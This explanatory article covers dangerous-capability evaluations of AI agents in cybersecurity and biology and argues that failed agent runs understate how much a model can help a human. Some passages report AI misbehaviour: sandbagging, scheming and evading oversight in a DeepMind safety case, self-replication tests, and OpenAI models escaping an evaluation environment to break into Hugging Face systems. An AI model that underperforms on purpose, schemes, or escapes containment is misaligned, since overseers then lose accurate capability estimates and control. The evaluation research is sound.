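# Failed agent runs and hidden domain knowledge in tests of harmful tasks

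## Agent tests of harmful tasks: what is run and what is scored

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI system could contribute to serious harm, for example by breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies run them before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent organisations run their own. The earliest evaluations mostly asked a chatbot questions. Newer ones often give the system a computer, a goal and a budget, and leave it to work alone. A run can fail because the system mishandled its tools or files, even though the model knew the subject well enough to help a person. The people who decide on release may still take the failure as a sign that the model is safe in that respect.

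### From language model to agent

A language model takes in and produces text in units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It cannot open a file or send a request over a network by itself. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses again until it stops. The software around the model is called the scaffold. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, say the scaffold includes tools, prompts and feedback loops. They distinguish it from the evaluation harness, the infrastructure that hosts the agent's working environment and handles the grading.

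A run starts with an instruction, a set of tools and some stopping conditions. At each step the model writes some reasoning and usually a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that the scaffold executes, such as to search the web, run code or edit a file. The tool's output, including any error messages, is added to the text the model reads at the next step. Runs range from a few tool calls to thousands of steps. A run ends when the agent submits its work as complete or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

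A grader then scores the result. It may be a comparison with a known answer, a set of software tests, or another language model with a marking scheme. Good graders don't rely on the agent's account of its work. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, and the grader should check whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

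How much text a run can use depends on two limits. The context window is the most tokens the model can take in at one step. A long run produces more than that, so the scaffold has to drop or summarise older material, and the agent may lose a fact it established hours earlier. The token budget is the total the evaluator allows for the whole run, and it depends partly on cost. According to The Decoder, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cost of a 100-million-token test at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and at $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model.

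The log, or transcript, of a run records all of its instructions, reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and grading. For *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, AISI collected logs of 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking challenges by agents built on nine models, and many of the logs were as long as a novel.

### Tests in cybersecurity and biology

The simplest format is the question-and-answer test. The model answers a question without tools or an agent loop, and the grader compares the answer with an expert's. In biology, a question might describe a laboratory procedure that went wrong and ask for the likely cause. The format measures what a model can state or work out in a single reply.

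Cybersecurity testing has moved furthest beyond chat-based probing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the institute has progressed since 2023 from such probing to single challenges and then to simulated attacks with many steps. The usual single challenge is a capture-the-flag task, in which the evaluator hides a string of characters, the flag, in a test system and the agent has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve it. Grading is simple because the agent either has the flag or does not. AISI sorts these tasks into levels from non-expert to expert and allows up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the easier levels and up to 50 million on the harder ones. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

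A real attack combines many of the narrow skills that each challenge tests separately, so evaluators also build cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to work through from start to finish. AISI's The Last Ones simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. With a budget of 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview captured the whole network in three of ten attempts. The range had no active defenders, and the agent was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company.

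AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off during these tests; had they been on, a refusal could have been mistaken for an inability to solve the range.

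Biology is harder to test from end to end because much of the work is done by hand at a laboratory bench, which a software agent cannot do. Agent tasks in biology therefore cover the parts that can be done on a computer, such as searching the literature, analysing data or writing a plan. Experts or a marking scheme have to judge the product, because there is rarely a result as clear-cut as the flag in a cybersecurity test.

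### How attempts become scores

A model's output varies from one run to the next, so evaluators repeat each task. The pass rate is the fraction of attempts that succeed, usually averaged over a set of tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of Zero Energy, a pass rate of 100%.

A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

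pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Three successes in ten on The Last Ones suggest a p of roughly 0.3, which gives a pass@5 (the probability of at least one success in five attempts) of 83%. Anthropic pairs pass@k with p^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds three times in four will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. A company that wants a dependable customer-service agent needs a high p^k. An attacker who can retry easily needs only one success, so pass@k is probably the better guide to risk, at least where a failed attempt does not alert the victim.

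The formula works for a single task but can be far off when applied to an average across tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports results for an agent running GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passes each of the mixed tasks half the time, its average pass rate is 50%, and the formula gives a pass@10 of 99.9%. The true figure would be about 67%, because the agent would fail about a third of the tasks on all ten attempts.

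METR also converts scores into human working time. It proposed this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. For most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then gives the agent six runs at each task and fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the human time t:

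P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b ln t)))

The constants a and b come from the fit, and a positive b means that the agent does worse on longer tasks. The 50% time horizon is the value of t where the curve crosses one half, exp(a/b). An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon does not measure the agent's own working time, and METR finds that the agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

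Some evaluators set the success threshold for a time horizon above 50%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from AISI, uses 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes, which AISI explains as meaning that the agent should succeed in about four in five attempts on tasks that would take a human expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's own set and the agent can use 2.5 million tokens on each. A different scaffold or token budget would give a different horizon.

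The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR also ran short of long tasks, and by May 2026 it was marking measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November. The new set has far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

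### Who relies on the results

AI companies use these scores to apply their safety frameworks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework as a company-wide policy that identifies dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and lays out the extra protections a model above it would require. Government institutes use the same scores for a different purpose. AISI tracks cyber capability to help governments prepare, and works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses. Independent evaluators give an outside view of a particular model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports average success of 100% on single challenges in simulated network attack and 52% in evasion. It concludes that offensive use of the model could endanger real systems, though the model did not succeed against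 fully hardened targets.

A safety case brings such evidence together in a written argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Regulators in nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. The developer has the burden of proof, and reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case in which the developer must show that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

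An inability argument is the variety of safety case that leans most on failed runs. It holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm, in any realistic setting and with no restrictions on its use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, break the argument into claims that all have to hold:

- A red team, meaning experts who play the part of an attacker, has worked out how users or the AI system itself could bring the harm about.
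- The red team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that cannot do them cannot carry out the harmful plans either.
- The system fails the proxy tasks even after training on them.
- That training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
- The system will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or its developer modifies it.
- The red team is good enough at finding strategies to compete with real users and with the system itself.

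Agent tests are proxy tasks, so a failed run is treated as evidence that the system lacks the capability. OpenAI can no longer make this argument about its two Astra models for attacks on a network like Zero Energy, but developers can still try it wherever agents fail.

### One run from start to failure

In an invented run, an agent receives a table with the heights of 240 tomato seedlings grown on 24 trays of ten. Half of the trays got a fertiliser. The agent's task is to estimate how many centimetres the fertiliser added, with a 95% confidence interval. The grader's reference answer is 3.2 cm, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.3 cm.

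The agent opens the table and notes in its reasoning that seedlings on one tray share light and water, so ten of them carry less information than ten from ten different trays. It chooses a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that allows for differences between trays, as a statistician would have. It notices that someone entered the heights for three trays in millimetres, converts them, and saves the corrected table as "clean.csv".

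To test its code on a small sample, the agent then copies the first 40 rows into a file that it also names "clean.csv", which overwrites the corrected table. The test works, and the agent starts what it believes is the full analysis. The program reads 40 seedlings from four trays, two with fertiliser and two without, and returns an effect of 1.1 cm with a very wide interval. The code is sound, so no error message appears. The output includes the number of rows, 40, but the agent overlooks it. It submits 1.1 cm with a paragraph that correctly explains why the trays matter.

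The grader compares the numbers with the reference and enters a zero. It does not read the paragraph.

Now suppose another agent attempts the task without the knowledge that trays matter. It keeps its files in order but treats the 240 seedlings as independent, so it reports the right effect with an interval that is much too narrow. The grader gives this run a zero too. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a pass/fail score discards the actions, tool calls and reasoning behind it. The agent that chose the right method therefore has the same pass rate as the agent that lacked the knowledge to choose it.

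## Why a failed run does not by itself show that a model gives no help

An evaluator who takes a failed run as a sign of safety relies on an inference that seldom appears in full. Written out, it has three lines:

1. The agent failed the task when it worked alone.
2. Therefore the model lacks the capability that the task measures.
3. Therefore a person who has the model is no better at the task than the same person without it.

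Line 1 is an observation. Evaluators sometimes get it wrong, but it is easier to defend than the two inferences. An automatic scorer may reject a correct answer, or a run may crash because a code library the task needs has gone offline. Evaluators can settle most of these cases by repairing the fault and running the task again.

### From failure to incapacity

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material can fail an exam because of nerves, and psychologists allow for this when they test people. Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers who test language models mostly apply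 the distinction in one direction, doubting that a success shows competence but accepting that a failure shows a lack of it.

A test can hide a model's competence by also requiring some other ability. Asking a model which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is the better sentence tests its grasp of grammar, but also its ability to make explicit judgements about sentences. Hu and Frank compared this method with a direct measure, the probability that the model assigns to each sentence, and the direct measure often gave better results. A limited computing budget can also hide competence. A model that fails a hard mathematics problem when it has to answer at once may solve it when it can write out more reasoning first.

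An agent run adds many demands of this kind. The agent has to format its tool calls, keep its files in order, read error messages and judge how much of its budget is left. The agent that overwrote its corrected table of seedling heights failed at file-keeping, which has little to do with statistics. Its score of zero shows that this model, in this scaffold and with this budget, did not finish the job. Elicitation is work on prompts, tools, training and budget meant to bring out the best a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats the result of any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

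### From incapacity to no help

Suppose that line 2 is true, and that no scaffold or budget would let the model finish the task alone. Line 3 still does not follow, because it concerns a different quantity. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the change in a user's capacity to cause harm when a frontier model assists, and proposes experiments that compare a person alone, a model alone and the two together. In terms of success rates,

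uplift = P(person with model succeeds) − P(person without model succeeds)

An agent test estimates P(model alone succeeds), which does not appear in the formula.

The quantities can be far apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose a job succeeds only if someone picks the right method and then carries it out without a serious slip, and that the two are independent. A novice working alone picks the right method 10% of the time and carries it out properly 90% of the time, and so succeeds in 9% of attempts. Agent A picks the right method 90% of the time but carries it out properly only 10% of the time, so it also succeeds in 9%. Agent B has the same two rates as the novice, so it succeeds in 9% too.

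If the novice takes the method from agent A and does the work in person, their joint success rate is 81%. With agent B it stays at 9%. An evaluator who ran the agents alone would see no difference between them, although agent A gives an uplift of 72 percentage points and agent B gives none. In practice, the uplift from agent A will often be smaller, because the novice may not follow the advice or be able to do the remaining work.

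### Knowledge, execution and unwillingness

Agent B has a knowledge deficit, meaning that it fails because it lacks the facts, methods or judgement of the subject. The agent that treated 240 seedlings on 24 trays as independent had the same deficit. Agent A has an execution deficit, because it fails to carry out the work even though the model understands the subject. The overwritten table is an example of an execution deficit.

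A run may also fail because the model refuses the task. An agent might decline to analyse the seedlings because the fertiliser contains a chemical that can be used in explosives. An evaluator learns nothing from that refusal about the agent's skill at statistics, and someone who gets round it has access to all of the model's knowledge. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds.

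Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is a less visible form of unwillingness because the agent appears to try. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers results up to 2025, describes models that could sometimes sandbag when prompted to. AISI had no evidence at that point of models doing so spontaneously.

Real failures are often harder to sort than the seedling examples. A useful test is to ask what a helper would have needed to know to fix the run.

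Two agents may take exactly the same actions and still have different deficits. For example, an agent might spend seven hours of an eight-hour budget on a method that any specialist would have dropped after ten minutes. If it takes a specialist to see that the method is hopeless, the agent lacked judgement of the subject, even though the failure looks like bad time management, and a novice working with it would have let it carry on. If the agent instead noted after ten minutes that the method was failing and continued anyway, it had an execution deficit, and anyone reading its notes could have stopped it.

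Knowledge that a model states when asked but does not use when it acts is harder still. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured how large this gap can be. They collected 328 records of simulated runs in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered, and used the same records to build three tests for nine models:

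- When the models read a short description of the situation and the action, they recognised the risk more than 98% of the time.
- When they read the full record of the run, they recognised it between 60% and 88% of the time.
- When the researchers put the models into the same situation just before the risky step and let them continue, they acted entirely safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

The 98% probably overstates what the models knew, because every scenario was risky and a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. But other results suggest that the models had much of the knowledge. A safety reminder in the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of safe actions from 18% to 55%. Adding a checker built on the same model, which used an abstract description of the situation to criticise each proposed action, raised it to 80%.

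For judging uplift, this is best classed as an execution deficit, since a person who asks the model the right question gets the right answer. However, a novice who does not know that a step is delicate will not ask about it, and the model's knowledge stays unused. Tang and colleagues also studied accident avoidance rather than harmful tasks, in models from 2023 to early 2025. Their result carries over to harmful tasks only if technical knowledge that an agent neglects is just as easy to bring out by asking.

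### How METR sorts failures

METR proposed a different way to categorize failures in 2024, as part of an elicitation procedure. The evaluator improves the agent on practice tasks, then scores it on a separate test set. How the evaluator handles a failure depends on its category.

A failure is spurious if it is easy to fix, does not reflect a real limit of capability, and has a fix that also works on nearly all other tasks. METR's examples include a bug that cuts off the instructions, an ethical refusal, and an agent that submits its answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. The evaluator has to deal with every spurious failure, even on the test set, by fixing the cause and rerunning the task, patching the fault and letting the run continue, or counting the run as a success.

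A real failure has no obvious fix. The evaluator tries hard to remove such failures on the practice tasks but keeps those that occur on the test set in the results.

Some failures involve a tradeoff, where a fix would help on the current task but might hurt performance on others. For example, an agent that runs out of tokens because it checks every step carefully would do better on this task if it hurried, but worse on tasks that need care. The evaluator can treat these failures as spurious, or work on the most important ones during practice and count any that remain on the test set as failures.

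METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them. They are a sensible guide to elicitation, but they sort failures by how easily a developer or evaluator could fix them, and a human partner may find different failures easy to fix. METR's list of real failures includes lacking domain knowledge, getting distracted from the goal, and struggling to use information from earlier in the run. A partner can make up for the last of these by keeping notes and pasting the relevant passage back in, but it takes an expert to make up for missing domain knowledge.

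The table lists each METR category with the kind of deficit involved and the help that would fix the run. METR assigns only the category.

| What goes wrong | METR's category | Kind of deficit | What a partner has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses on ethical grounds | Spurious | Unwillingness | A way round the refusal |
| Submits unchecked work with budget left | Spurious | Execution | A request to check it |
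| Loses track of information from earlier in the run | Real | Execution | Notes, or the earlier text |
| Gets distracted from the goal | Real | Execution | A reminder |
| Reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Real | Knowledge | Expertise in the subject |
| Checks every step until the budget runs out | Tradeoff | Execution | More budget, or an instruction to move on |
| Persists with an unpromising strategy | Tradeoff | Either | Attention if the agent's notes show the trouble, expertise if they do not |

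METR comes close to the question of human help when it discusses spurious failures. Many of these are failures of disposition, such as giving up early or waiting for a confirmation that will never come. METR's test for them is that attentive people who can follow complex instructions but have no domain expertise can detect and correct them, that GPT-4 can learn to identify examples accurately, and that the same failure recurs and mostly errs in the same direction. METR wrote the test to decide which faults an evaluator should repair, but a patient novice using the model would also fit the description of the people in the first condition. Many cases of distraction and lost context, which METR lists as real failures, would meet that condition too.

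An evaluator can follow METR's procedure exactly and still record a zero for an agent that understood the subject but forgot an earlier result. METR was mainly concerned with autonomous capabilities, and the zero is a fair measure of those. It is misleading when used as evidence of how much the model helps people who use it.

### From agent scores to human uplift in a safety case

A careful inability argument is an explicit attempt to bridge that gap. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it is not capable enough. The template starts from a risk model made up of an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Two sets of capture-the-flag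 challenges serve as proxy tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them.

The template then groups attackers into tiers of skill. By its definition, a model "cannot uplift" the non-expert if it cannot raise that person's performance to at least the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Evaluators can't tell which agent score would be of practical use to an attacker unless they know how people in each tier would score on the challenges without the model.

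This clearly improves on the three-line inference, because the claim is about a person with the model. The evidence may still come from an agent. Goemans and colleagues allow for fully automated tests, automated tests with some human hints or oversight, and experiments in which people work with the model. The one they develop in detail is an automated test with oversight. They have a good reason to include automation, because an attacker with technical skills could build an agent that achieves more than the attacker would by chatting with the model.

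But an automated score is indirect evidence of how much the model helps a non-expert who works alongside it. The agent and the non-expert may each score below the apprentice alone but above the apprentice together, as agent A and the novice did. To rule this out, the developer needs data on people using the model, or a strong argument that the agent's score predicts how they would do.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that human uplift experiments are expensive and hard to design, partly because volunteers lack the motives and constraints of real attackers. They accept that an inability case is less credible without reliable uplift data. They also note that comparing skill tiers leaves out attacks that AI makes larger or more frequent without making the attacker more skilled.

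### The agent that needs one approval

Autonomy thresholds in company safety frameworks raise the same difficulty in a simpler form. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver steps in when the agent meets an obstacle, such as an action that needs sign-off, while an observer can only watch the agent or switch it off.

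Suppose a framework sets a threshold that an agent crosses if it can earn its own revenue. One agent, whose user only observes, earns revenue and crosses the threshold. Another stops to get its user's approval, receives none during the test, and fails. Feng and colleagues argue that the two agents carry similar risks if a simple approval would let the second one earn the money, even though a developer might conclude from the test that the second is safer.

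This argument rests on a hypothetical case and has not been tested by experiment, but it is persuasive when the only missing help is a yes. Saying yes takes seconds and requires no knowledge, and anyone who wanted the outcome would do it. The argument is weaker when the agent needs more help. An approver may also have to provide passwords or get the agent out of a failed state, and an attacker may lack the access or skill to do so. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the least user involvement an agent needs to succeed.

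### When a failed run does count

The argument that a model can be helpful despite a failed run assumes a person who wants to cause harm and works with the model, but some threats involve no such person. The think tank CSIS, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, describes the question behind dangerous-capability tests as what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases itself, to accomplish. If the threat is the agent itself, its weaknesses in carrying out a task should not be discounted. For example, an agent that loses track of its plan while trying to copy itself to another server has failed, however much it knows about servers, because no human accomplice is there to remind it.

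In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered autonomous threats speculative and left them to later work. CSIS reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Execution can improve quickly, as in AISI's tests of self-replication, where success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

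Even for autonomous threats, a failed test is weaker evidence of inability than it seems. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The company reasoned that the model would need both great skill at evading oversight and awareness of its own situation, and that its poor results on proxy tasks showed it lacked at least one of them. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks. But the results only weakly supported the claim that it lacks them in actual use, where it might have other tools and more accumulated context. The reviewers also found no proof that the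 model had not been sandbagging.

An agent that executes badly can still cause harm. Barrett and colleagues cite the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The crash required privileged access and a mistake, but no stealth.

Help that only an expert can use adds little for a novice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points to a large gap between describing a dangerous design with an AI system's help and executing it in a laboratory, especially for people without the relevant expertise. If an agent's plan contains an error that only a specialist would notice, or the work calls for trained hands, a novice gets stuck where the agent did. This argument holds for novices who lack the same skill that the model fails to supply. It does not cover a trained person from a neighbouring field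 who can spot the error but could not have written the plan. It also fails, even for novices, when the fault is one that any careful reader would catch, such as a missing file or a forgotten instruction.

A failed run is still some evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to help. Barrett and colleagues ask whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, and the same question works here. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to know or not know a subject well enough to help, and that a model without the knowledge would fail the agent task 99% of the time. If execution trouble is so common that a model with the knowledge would fail 80% of the time, one failure lowers the probability that it has the knowledge from 50% to about 45%. If a model with the knowledge would fail only 10% of the time, the same failure lowers the probability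 to about 9%. The size of the drop depends on how often agents that know the subject fail for other reasons, which an evaluator cannot learn from the failed run alone.

More runs reduce the uncertainty about an agent's success rate. If an agent fails K independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper limit on its success rate p is the solution of (1 − p)^K = 0.05, which is about 3/K for large K. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies this rule to 128 attempts, which gives a limit of about 2.3%. METR gives an agent six attempts at each task, and if all six fail, the exact limit is 39%. These limits apply only to the agent and set-up tested. If the same flaw in the scaffold caused every failure, repeating the run a thousand times would give a more precise success rate for the flawed set-up but almost no information about the model's knowledge.

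Developers can also answer that they leave a safety margin. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing agents on easier versions of a dangerous task and on its components, to show that a model is far from the capability rather than just short of it. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a buffer for a year of expected improvement in scaffolds and prompts, and another for further training. Once the model has used up the buffers, the developer has to write a new case. Goemans and colleagues also rely on conservative thresholds to allow for gains that the evaluator failed to find.

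A margin is convincing when the model also fails at the easy components that test knowledge of the subject, since a partner could then get little help from it. It is much less convincing when the evaluator measures only the length or difficulty of the tasks the agent can finish alone. Agent A might fail at both short and long tasks because it mishandles files, and so appear to be years away from being dangerous. The buffers in Buhl and colleagues' sketch allow for better software and more training, but not for a person who steps in. The margin can also disappear quickly, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range.

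## The mathematics of error over many steps

A model's failure rate on a subject it knows well depends heavily on the length of the task. An agent that makes an error on one step in a hundred finishes a five-step task 95% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time, although it has the same knowledge in both. The kind of errors the agent makes determines how many of these failures a person working with it could correct.

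### From one step to many

Suppose that a task has n steps and that all of them have to go right. The chance of success is then a product:

P(success) = π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ

Here πᵢ is the probability that the agent does step i well enough, given that it did all the earlier steps well enough. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any task of this kind. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec (2025) starts an analysis of METR's data from this rule and deliberately leaves open what counts as a step.

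Three further assumptions make the product easy to use:

- The steps are independent, so what happened earlier does not change the agent's chances now.
- The agent has the same success rate p at every step.
- The agent never recovers from an error, so a single one ruins the run.

All n factors then equal p, and

P(success) = p^n

To find the longest task that the agent finishes with probability s, set p^n = s and take logarithms. This gives n ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

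n = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this number the horizon length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. For a 50% chance of success, it is about 14 steps if p is 95%, 69 if p is 99%, and 693 if p is 99.9%. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times as long but would barely change the score on a test made of single questions.

None of the three assumptions is quite true. Agents read error messages and fix some of their mistakes, so their real success rate can be higher than p^n. It can also be lower if one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues observed this effect in models that answer without reasoning first, but not in reasoning models.

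*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares the formula with 23,392 runs by ten models. Success rates were sometimes lower and sometimes higher than it predicts, so it is best used as a baseline. Qwen3 30B succeeded at 75.8% of short tasks. On tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758^4, or 33%, and the model succeeded at 22%. But the average success rate across all ten models was 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones, whereas a constant error rate would have lowered it. Three of the models succeeded at least 79% of the time on the longest tasks.

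### The half-life model and its revision

Real tasks rarely come divided into equal steps. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, got round this by using METR's measure of length, the time t that a human expert needs. His model concerns the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next short stretch of work given that nothing has gone wrong so far. If the hazard rate is constant, success decays like a radioactive element:

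P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

The half-life h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The chance of success is again p^n, with each minute of human work as a step. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

Under the model, the 80% horizon should also be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

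Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. A reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton the month before had changed his mind. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis with one more parameter:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ stretches the curve, and the shape k determines whether the hazard rate, (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1), is constant (k = 1), falls with t (k below 1) or rises (k above 1). An extra parameter always improves the fit, so a better fit alone would not have persuaded Ord. He was persuaded because k was below 1 for every model. He puts the typical value for agents at about 0.6. Human professionals had a k of about 0.37, so their success falls off more slowly on very long tasks.

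To compare the two curves, it helps to write the Weibull curve in terms of the 50% horizon h:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

On a task four times as long as the horizon, the half-life model gives a success rate of 0.5^4, or about 6%. The Weibull curve with k = 0.7 changes the exponent to 4^0.7, or 2.64, and gives about 16%. On a task a quarter as long as the horizon, the half-life model gives the higher rate, 84% compared with 77% for the Weibull curve. The gap is larger still when near-certainty is required. An agent with a two-hour horizon would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 1.7 minutes under the half-life model, but only up to 17 seconds under the Weibull curve.

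METR (2026) tried a Weibull curve alongside its own logistic one, and the two predicted results on unseen tasks about equally well, so METR's data cannot settle which curve is right. The choice matters when an evaluator argues from failures on medium tasks to safety on long ones, because that argument depends on the far end of the curve. At four times the horizon, someone who assumed a constant hazard rate when k was 0.7 would understate the agent's chance of success by more than half.

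### A partner who repairs errors

Both curves describe an agent working alone. Now suppose that a partner watches the run and repairs a share c of the agent's errors before they do any damage. A step goes wrong only if the agent makes an error, with probability 1 − p, and the partner fails to repair it, with probability 1 − c. Over n steps,

P(success) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]^n

Agents A and B from the earlier example, which had equal scores but different deficits, now attempt a 40-step task. Agent A understands the subject but is careless, and gets each step right 95% of the time. Working alone, it succeeds in 0.95^40, or about 13%, of its runs.

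Agent B gets each of 39 routine steps right 99.9% of the time, but the remaining step requires knowledge of the subject, and B gets that one right only 13.4% of the time. Its chance of success on the whole task is 0.999^39 × 0.134, which is also about 13%.

A partner who knows nothing about the subject but repairs 80% of execution errors, such as a wrong file name or a forgotten instruction, would help Agent A much more than Agent B. Agent A's error rate per step would fall from 5% to 1%, and its success rate would rise to 0.99^40, or about 67%. Agent B's routine steps would become nearly perfect, but its success rate would stay at about 13% because the partner can't help with the step that needs knowledge. The table shows the results for better and worse partners.

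| Share of execution errors repaired | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13% |
| 50% | 36% | 13% |
| 80% | 67% | 13% |
| 90% | 82% | 13% |
| All | 100% | 13% |

The evaluator cannot distinguish the two agents by their unaided scores, however many runs are added. A shorter task might distinguish them, because agent A would succeed on ten routine steps 60% of the time and agent B 99%. A score far below what an agent's horizon predicts can therefore be a sign that the agent lacks some piece of knowledge.

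If agent B's partner knew the subject and could also repair 80% of the errors on the knowledge step, B would succeed about 82% of the time. But such a person might have managed the task without B, in which case the high joint score would be weak evidence of uplift.

By the same formula, a partner that repairs 80% of errors raises agent A's 50% horizon from about 14 steps to 69, roughly five times as long. The half-life model gives the same result, because dividing a constant hazard rate by five multiplies every horizon by five. On a Weibull curve with k = 0.7, the horizon would grow about tenfold. At the doubling time of seven months that METR first measured, agents would take about 16 months to make a fivefold gain on their own, so a safety margin that allowed for one year of progress at that pace would not cover the gain from this partner.

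The 80% figure is invented, and the formula optimistically assumes that the partner notices errors in time, never spoils a correct step, and catches every kind of error equally well. In practice, an overwritten table that produces no error message is harder to notice than a crash. Agent A makes only about two errors in 40 steps, but the partner has to check all 40 to find them.

### What repeated attempts add

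Someone without the patience to supervise a run could restart it instead. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds (pass@10) is about 75% for both agent A and agent B.

The person benefits only if they can recognise the successful attempt. Someone who picks one of the ten at random still has a 13% chance of picking a correct one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as pass@k minus the success rate after selection. With random selection, the gap in this example is 62 percentage points.

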